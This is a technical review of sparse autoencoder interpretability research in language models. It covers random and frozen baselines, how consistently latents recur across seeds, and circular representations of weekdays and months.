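*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures a model's computation more directly. The method trains one SAE on the input of a layer's feed-forward part and another on its output, and encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. The method made these dependencies much sparser in trained transformers than in random ones. Even with ordinary SAEs, they were somewhat sparser in the trained models. A list of the tokens that activate a latent doesn't show these dependencies, so this measure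 can detect learned structure that an auto-interpretability score misses.

### What a random network can test

The main reply to Heap and colleagues is that a random network also processes text. It transforms every token in a fixed way, and its activations carry information about its input. If a latent responds to "trainers", an explanation that mentions that word is correct, and its high score is not a false positive. Adebayo and colleagues made a related point about images, that random networks can have useful representations and that an explanation that does not depend on the weights may still be informative about the architecture.

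The reply is right that the score measures whether an explanation predicts a latent's activity. This supports the modest claim that the structure is in the data, but it does not justify the common practice of treating high scores as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. Heap and colleagues themselves reject the opposite conclusion, that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

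The control tests whether the structure exceeds what simpler properties of the text and the architecture predict. The average auto-interpretability score fails this test. Latents that combine high entropy with a good explanation are promising candidates for passing it, as is the sparsity of the dependencies between latents. If a difference between the trained and random transformers remains when the architecture, the text and the scale of the weights are the same, it must come from how the learned weights are arranged. The control then also supports the claim that the structure arises in the model and not only in the text.

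Comparing a trained transformer with a random one does not test whether the trained model uses the structure the autoencoder finds. A trained model has to distinguish one word from another, so it may well depend on single-token information that a random model also contains.

The control also replaces the whole model. Other nulls change less, for example by randomising parts of the SAE, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), or by generating artificial activations that match the trained model's simpler statistics. Following the use of permuted labels in the work on saliency maps, one could also train a language model on text with its words in random order. That model would learn how common each word is, but it would have no grammar or meaning to learn.

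## Sparse autoencoders with random parts and different random seeds

Training an SAE on a random transformer shows how much the SAE's results depend on what the language model has learned. Other controls keep the trained model and change the SAE. If some of the SAE's weights stay at random values and its scores remain high, those scores are poor evidence that the SAE has found the model's features. Researchers can also retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether it learns the same latents.

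### Known features in artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ at random in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so it had exactly the right size and sparsity. For each feature, they then looked for the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with it.

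They compared four designs. TopK keeps the $k$ most active latents for every token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs or their training caused the failure.

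In a more realistic version, the feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The others recovered 7 to 9%, and nearly all of these were among the most frequent.

The training loss gives an SAE little reason to do better. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$, so features more frequent than $q$ account for the following share of all activity:

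$$\frac{p_{\max}-q}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

The most frequent 43% of the features account for about 99% of the activity, so an SAE that finds only these loses very little. The most frequent 8% account for about 55%, which is less than the 71% of variance that the weaker designs explained. Those SAEs must therefore have reconstructed part of the data with latents that match no true feature.

Explained variance was still a useful guide to which design worked best. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, JumpReLU 84%, BatchTopK 80% and Matryoshka 77%. The average similarity between the true features and their best-matching latents followed the same order: 0.64, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.31.

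### Three baselines with random parts

For real activations, the researchers built three baselines. In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction keeps its random starting value and only the encoder learns. In the frozen encoder, a fixed random projection of the activation determines when a latent responds, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder and decoder both learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. If a direction falls below this limit after a training step, the researchers move it back to the limit.

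They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

Four tests compared the baselines with full training. Explained variance measured how well each SAE reconstructed its input. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations of 200 latents per SAE and used them to judge which of 100 passages activated each latent. Sparse probing predicted labelled properties of a text from the best one or five latents. For causal editing, the researchers replaced some latents' values on a word such as "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in, but not its answer about which language people speak there.

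The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average.

| Test | Full training | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
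| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match full training in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores. The sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, as does the best reconstruction score of 0.79.

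"Match" also overstates the result. Across both models and all three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

Causal editing also has the problem that an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because the score averages whether the target attribute changed and whether the other attributes stayed the same. One Llama baseline failed to train, explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, but it still scored 0.485 for causal editing. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. The causal editing comparisons for Llama and for layer 19 of Gemma, where full training scored 0.51, are therefore almost uninformative.

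At layer 12, full training scored 0.22 above this floor and the frozen decoder only 0.05, so random directions are much worse for editing than learned ones. Sparse probing is less sensitive to the difference. With one latent, the frozen decoder kept 87% of full training's advantage over guessing, and with five it kept 85%.

The frozen encoder produced some interpretable latents too. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Only 160 of the 73,728 latents are active at a time, so each responds to about 0.2% of tokens on average. The tokens that lie furthest along a given direction in a trained model's activations are probably often related, even if the direction is random, which may explain these scores.

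### What a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen decoder provides the most striking scores, so a lot depends on how much it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues describe its changes as "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions. If a latent starts at the unit vector $\mathbf{w}_0$, training can move it as far as

$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{w}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}_0$. This is a turn of 37 degrees. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. A latent that turns towards a feature can reach 0.6, about 29 times the similarity expected by chance. With 73,728 starting directions, the best one for a given feature begins at about 0.09 and can reach 0.67.

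The paper uses a different calculation, which correctly shows that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is less than one in $10^{315}$. A soft-frozen latent therefore cannot point exactly along such a feature, but it can still learn a great deal about the feature.

Several latents can also work together. Suppose $m$ latents all turn as far as they can towards the same feature and become active together. Their random parts are almost perpendicular, so these add up to a length of only $0.8\sqrt{m}$, while the learned parts add up to $0.6m$. The cosine similarity between their sum and the feature is

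$$\frac{0.6\,m}{\sqrt{0.36\,m^2 + 0.64\,m}}$$

which is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. An SAE with 160 active latents can afford some duplication of this kind, although we don't know that the trained ones used it.

The researchers also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95. The table includes the completely frozen decoder, which started from the same kind of random directions, and shows how long the learned part can be under each limit.

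| Minimum cosine similarity with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing get only slightly worse as the limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.95. But letting the directions move even to 0.95 recovers 62% of the explained variance, and most of the causal editing performance, that is lost with a fully frozen decoder. This small change in angle matters to the result, so the soft-frozen decoder is not a null in which the SAE learns no directions.

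Sparse probing hardly changes because it uses only the latents' activity. The encoder determines that activity, and it learns freely in both decoder baselines. The same applies to the interpretability score. Only the frozen encoder tests whether random patterns of activity can do well on these measures, and it scored lower.

Early training results had suggested the limit of 0.8. After 5% of its training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance (86% at the end), and most of its directions had moved little. This shows that reconstruction improves before the directions settle, but the directions may still move far from their starting values later in training.

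*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers evidence that trained directions contain useful information. It used an SAE's decoder as the starting point for a slower method of dictionary learning. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of the underlying factors, the decoder from a TopK SAE began at 0.87 and a random dictionary at 0.30. The SAE's decoder reached 0.94 within five rounds of learning, while the random dictionary took about 50. Both eventually arrived at the same solution, so the SAE's advantage was speed.

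The frozen baselines therefore support only the conclusion that an SAE can score well on interpretability or sparse probing without having learned the model's own feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues present the study as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### How many latents recur

If SAE training finds a model's true features, it should find much the same ones from any random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two TopK SAEs for one layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in the random seed for their starting weights.

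The latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the share was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

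With nine seeds in the Pythia experiment, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. The share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that eventually reaches zero. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it.

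Latents without a counterpart were harder to explain on average, but many had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A researcher who looked only at the explanation would have no reason to suspect that this latent would be missing from a second run.

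The latents that recur across seeds show that fully trained SAEs learn directions the soft-frozen baseline cannot reach, at least for a large share of their latents. Suppose two latents from different seeds both turn towards the same feature as far as that baseline allows. Each then consists of 0.8 of its own random start and 0.6 of the shared feature. Their starts are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between the two latents is about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Even if each begins unusually close to the feature, the similarity is only about 0.5. A match at 0.7 therefore requires at least one of the latents to move well beyond the limit.

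Comparisons between SAEs trained from the same seed need more caution. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, was trained from the same seed. Some of the similarity between its SAEs may therefore come from the starting weights.

### Repeatable latents that are not basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reported much higher agreement. Among their GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder similarity above 0.7. Their SAEs used ReLU and a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and most had smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues also compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose, too, found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK.

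Yet Leask and colleagues argued that these repeatable latents are not canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, it captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%.

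Other latents in the larger SAEs appeared to combine several simpler ones. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Reconstructing a blue square takes a total activity of 2 with a separate latent for each direction, but only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ with a single "blue square" latent. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, but a larger one can lower its penalty by using nine, one for each combination.

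To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

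The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles its representation of Einstein from these parts. But it is evidence against treating the larger SAE's latents as indivisible, even though the same latents may appear in every run.

### Training for more repeatable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable each latent was. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if it had a counterpart there with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The choice of design strongly affected the results.

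| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity at once. In this table, the designs with more stable latents reconstruct the activations less accurately. TopK is the least repeatable, although it recovered known features best in the artificial data. Longer training helped, but about 8% of TopK's latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

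Most of the useful information is in the stable latents. Removing them damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable latents did. The fourfold difference in number roughly compensates for unstable latents being active less often. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words more often, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them and in 11% of explanations of stable latents.

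Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The selection partly explains its greater stability, but not its good reconstruction. They also list other approaches from 2025, such as tying latents to examples in the data, training on text that the model itself generated, and forcing latents into a fixed order of importance.

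Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that repeatable directions are not enough. Two SAEs can have the same decoder and still use it differently. Suppose the dictionary includes the directions $\mathbf{a}=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{b}=(0,1)$ and $\mathbf{c}=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$(2,1) = 2\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{a}+\sqrt2\,\mathbf{c}$$

Both descriptions are exact and use two active latents, so a TopK loss does not distinguish them. One SAE would activate a latent for $\mathbf{b}$, and the other a latent for $\mathbf{c}$. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this ambiguity even when every run learns the same directions. They also show that the descriptions become nearly unique if latents that occur together have distinct enough directions. Their modified TopK design, iSAE, reconstructs activations better and gives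 more repeatable results.

Other changes do not remove the ambiguity. *RT-TopKSAE* modifies how training signals pass through the TopK step, but its designers acknowledge that several equally valid decompositions remain possible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional scores do not guarantee that an SAE's features will reproduce.

### Rotating one model onto another

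All of these experiments vary the SAE but keep the language model fixed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, instead compared separately trained models, using a set of tiny transformers that track nested brackets and nine versions of Pythia 70M. An SAE trained on one model failed on the others, often with negative explained variance, which means it did worse than always predicting the average activation.

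McCann then looked for a rotation that would align the models. If the rows of $A_0$ and $A_1$ are two models' activations for the same text, with their means subtracted, the best orthogonal matrix is

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{T}O=I}\lVert A_1O-A_0\rVert$$

where the double bars denote the root of the summed squared entries. After this rotation, the original SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the other Pythia models. McCann concluded that independently trained models compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation, so latents transfer between models once we undo it.

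The reconstruction scores are weak support for this because McCann's control scored almost as high. On one of the bracket models, the SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance in Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98 to 99% for the other bracket models' real activations after rotation. A high score may therefore show only that the rotation has aligned the two models' covariances.

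A better test is whether the same latent responds at the same places in the text. The average correlation between a latent's activity on two Pythia models was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. After rotation, between 15 and 51% of the latents in each layer had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation therefore recovers some real correspondence, but much less than we would expect from the reconstruction.

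Another of McCann's findings does not fit the explanation. When he trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model, the most similar decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. McCann takes this to mean that the decoders match while the encoders use rotated coordinates. But a decoder's output is in the same coordinates as the activations. If two models' activations differed by a random rotation, a shared feature's directions in the two models would have a typical similarity of only $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$.

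If the SAEs shared a starting seed and their decoder directions moved little during training, these high similarities could come from the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose warned of this for Gemma Scope. Retraining the SAEs with different seeds would test this explanation.

### What repeatability can establish

Training SAEs with different random seeds can reveal latents that depend on a particular seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, this test was more informative than the interpretability score, because explanations still scored well but most of the stable latents disappeared. The size of the dictionary may have contributed. GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens and the SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so an SAE that mainly identifies tokens cannot have a latent for each one. SAEs trained with different seeds could then combine or omit different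 tokens.

A latent can also recur across seeds without being a feature of the model. For example, freezing the same random decoder in every run gives perfect agreement. A bias in the method can have the same effect, just as PCA finds the same waves in any sufficiently smooth data. If the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape, it will do so whatever the seed. Agreement between seeds shows that a latent doesn't depend on the random start, but it may still depend on things the runs share, such as the text, the loss and the size of the dictionary.

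A latent that fails to recur is also not necessarily meaningless. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region of activation space with three perpendicular latents, and another has a latent that points equally between them, in the direction $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. Its cosine similarity to each of the three is $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7, although it lies within the same region.

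Gerasimov and colleagues created a similar situation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features general directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly with every random seed. Latents for the other 20 recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs consistently found roughly the right plane.

They think many unstable latents in GPT-2 arise in the same way, because the unstable latents from one seed span much the same region as those from another. But that region's effective dimension is 59 to 65% of the whole space, and a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture about 59% of the squared length of a random direction. We need to compare the overlap with this baseline to tell how much of it is surprising.

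Further training provided separate evidence that unstable latents can be useful. When the researchers continued to train a dictionary of highly repeatable latents, some of those latents shifted towards directions that seldom recur. The new directions presumably improved the reconstruction, since the training rewards better reconstruction.

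## Circles for days and months in language models

Several latents can together describe a property that none of them describes alone. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. This is the closest counterpart in language models to the rotations in motor cortex, because in both cases researchers saw a circle in a plane that they had picked from many. But each day has a roughly fixed position on the circle, so a rotation would occur only if the model moved from one day's position to another's to compute an answer.

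### How the search found the circles

Engels and colleagues used existing SAEs for GPT-2 and trained their own for three layers of Mistral 7B. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, which gave 1,000 clusters for GPT-2. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's latents alone, left out tokens where none of them was active, and ran PCA on the result.

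They had reason to expect circles in such clusters. Two perpendicular latents can describe a circle, but most points on it need both. Many latents spread around the circle describe it more sparsely, since each handles only nearby points. Neighbouring latents in this arrangement have similar directions. In a test with artificial points on a circle, the sparsity loss was 1.93 for an SAE with two latents and about 1.27 for one with ten. The ten latents settled at different places on the same circle when the random seed changed.

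In layer 7 of GPT-2, the representations of the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century formed three separate circles, each in calendar order. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The circle was usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the latents responded. The researchers picked out these examples by eye and plotted the components that showed the circle best.

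A search like this can produce false positives, but the order of the labels provides a check. Ignoring the starting point and direction, seven days can be arranged around a circle in $6!/2 = 360$ orders, and twelve months in about 20 million. If the labels were random, the best of four planes would show the days in the right order at most about 1% of the time, and the months about once in five million, so the choice of plane can't explain the order. However, random labels are an easy null to beat, because anything that makes neighbouring months similar will tend to put them in order.

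### Irreducible features

A cloud of points in a plane may be just two unrelated features plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts $a$ and $b$ such that either the parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or the cloud is a mixture. In a mixture, some of the points form a separate group with fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A feature is irreducible if it can't be split in either way.

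Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{\mathbf{v},c}\ P\Big(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the points $\mathbf{f}$ that fit into a narrow band around a straight line, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. The weekday cluster had an $S$ of 0.95 bits and an $M_\epsilon$ of 0.475. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score about 2 bits and 0.29, so the real points are arranged much less regularly.

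Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by $S(1-M_\epsilon)$, and days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Months came 105th when the scores were combined another way. Both scores ignore which day each point belongs to, so swapping the labels for Tuesday and Friday would not change them. They can suggest which clusters to look at, but they do not detect ordered circles. The researchers acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that they do not know why the search found so few interpretable examples.

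### Adding days as angles

A circle is a convenient place to do arithmetic that wraps around. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, each day is a turn of $360^\circ/7 \approx 51.4^\circ$. Two days after Saturday is then

$$5\times51.4^\circ + 2\times51.4^\circ = 257.1^\circ + 102.9^\circ = 360^\circ$$

which is the same position as $0^\circ$, or Monday. On a number line, the sum would be 7, and a further step would have to subtract a week. A network can add the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by multiplying their coordinates:

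$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic are known to work this way. To test whether language models do the same, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of day and interval, and similar prompts for months.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
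| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 represents days and months in circles but cannot do arithmetic with them, so finding a circle is not enough to conclude that a model calculates with it.

### Editing a model's position on the circle

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers reduced the activation on the day or month token to five principal components and fitted a linear probe from these to the day's position on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, it should now give the answer for the new day.

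They compared this edit with three others: copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, copying only its top five components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Editing the circle also usually worked better than copying the top five components, but that comparison is unfair. Copying the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the original day, whereas the circle edit erased any such trace. The comparison with the whole activation is more convincing because it shows that two coordinates are nearly enough to specify the day for the model.

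Interventions in the plane from the SAE cluster also shifted the model toward the new answer. The researchers subtracted the new answer's logit (the model's raw score) from the original answer's. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58 with a probe fitted to the principal components and −2.01 with one fitted in the SAE plane. These differences make the new answer about 13 and 7 times as probable as the original. When the researchers applied the same two probes to layer 6, the SAE probe still reached −2.32, while the principal-component probe had almost no effect (0.03).

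They also moved the activation to points across the plane, from the circle's centre out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle. This supports the claim that the model reads the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that the model adds by rotating around the circle, because a model that used the plane only to look up one of seven days would behave the same way.

### Llama adds in base ten

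*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B does the addition in questions about days and months. It also found circles for both, but the model did not add by rotating around them. When asked for the month six months after August, the model added 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14 and later converted 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying parts of activations between prompts. The part that carries the result is in layer 18, on the last token. Copying it from a question about months into a plain addition prompt made the model output the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it added an extra hundred and wrote 114 instead of 14. It never output a month. Copying in the other direction made the model answer with the correct month about as often as it does on ordinary month questions.

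These exchanges can distinguish ordinary addition from rotation. On a circle of twelve months, a sum of 21 is a turn of 630 degrees, which ends at the same place as a sum of 9, September. If Llama added by rotation, the two sums would have the same position on the circle, but the copied activations produced different numbers. The model's mistakes are also consistent with ordinary addition. Most occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, which a rotation would handle like any other sum. Although the result was present from layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

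The addition does involve circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward part. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because moving an activation from August to October on the month circle changes the number that goes into the sum. The circle can therefore supply the month even if the model does the addition elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently, and Mistral could still add by rotation.

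### Points between the days

If the circle represents time, points between two days should represent times too. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Monday, which they took as evidence of a continuous representation of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with suitable controls. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much as clock times did.

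They then moved the activation up to halfway to the next day and had the model complete prompts with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moves of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. When prompts expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction rather than into the gap between days.

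An experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) seems to favour a continuous circle. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved along it in small steps. The model's answer passed smoothly from one day to the next, whereas a straight path made it jump between distant days. The curve scored 0.34 and the straight path 0.93 on a measure of how far the outputs differed from the model's natural ones. For months, the scores were 0.36 and 1.09.

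But Wurgaft and colleagues intervened in layer 28 of 32, where the activation is close to being an answer. When Gupta and colleagues moved around the circle in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They found that the scores for the weekday words cause only part of this pattern. On present evidence, the weekday circle is better described as seven separate positions in a ring than as a continuous circle.

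### What the superposition hypothesis leaves out

The superposition hypothesis explains how a model can hold more features than it has dimensions, but not how those features are arranged. In its simplest form, features point in nearly perpendicular directions, and any remaining overlap is interference that training keeps small. Swapping the directions for Tuesday and Friday would leave the total overlap the same, so the hypothesis gives no reason for the days to be in order. Adding a table of the overlaps between all pairs of features would restate the geometry without explaining it, because those overlaps determine the arrangement apart from an overall rotation.

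Engels and colleagues propose a revised hypothesis in which an activation is the sum of many sparse features, each of which can have several dimensions. Under this hypothesis, the weekday circle counts as a single two-dimensional feature. The hypothesis allows for the circle but doesn't explain the order of the days around it.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap can be useful when features occur together. They trained autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. In 81% of passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they tend to appear with.

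How the network arranges features also depends on how tightly it has to compress the data. The network arranged twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular to one another.

### Deriving the circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. They start with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. If word $i$ has frequency $P_i$, and words $i$ and $j$ occur together with frequency $P_{ij}$, the principal components of the embeddings are approximately eigenvectors of the matrix

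$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that, for months, it depends only on the number of months $d$ between them, so that $M_{ij} = C(d)$. Multiplying a cosine wave by this matrix then gives

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12} = \Big[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

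where $m$ is the month and $k$ is the number of cycles per year. The sine terms cancel because $C(d) = C(-d)$. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and a sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue. Plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle. The mathematics is the same as for the waves that PCA finds in smooth data.

For example, if the association between two months halves with each month of separation, the circle with one turn per year accounts for 44% of the variance between months, and a second circle with two turns per year accounts for 22%.

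Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average association between months at each separation predicted the values for individual pairs well ($R^2 = 0.87$). The first four components of the embeddings matched the two predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second, compared with the predicted 30 and 60.

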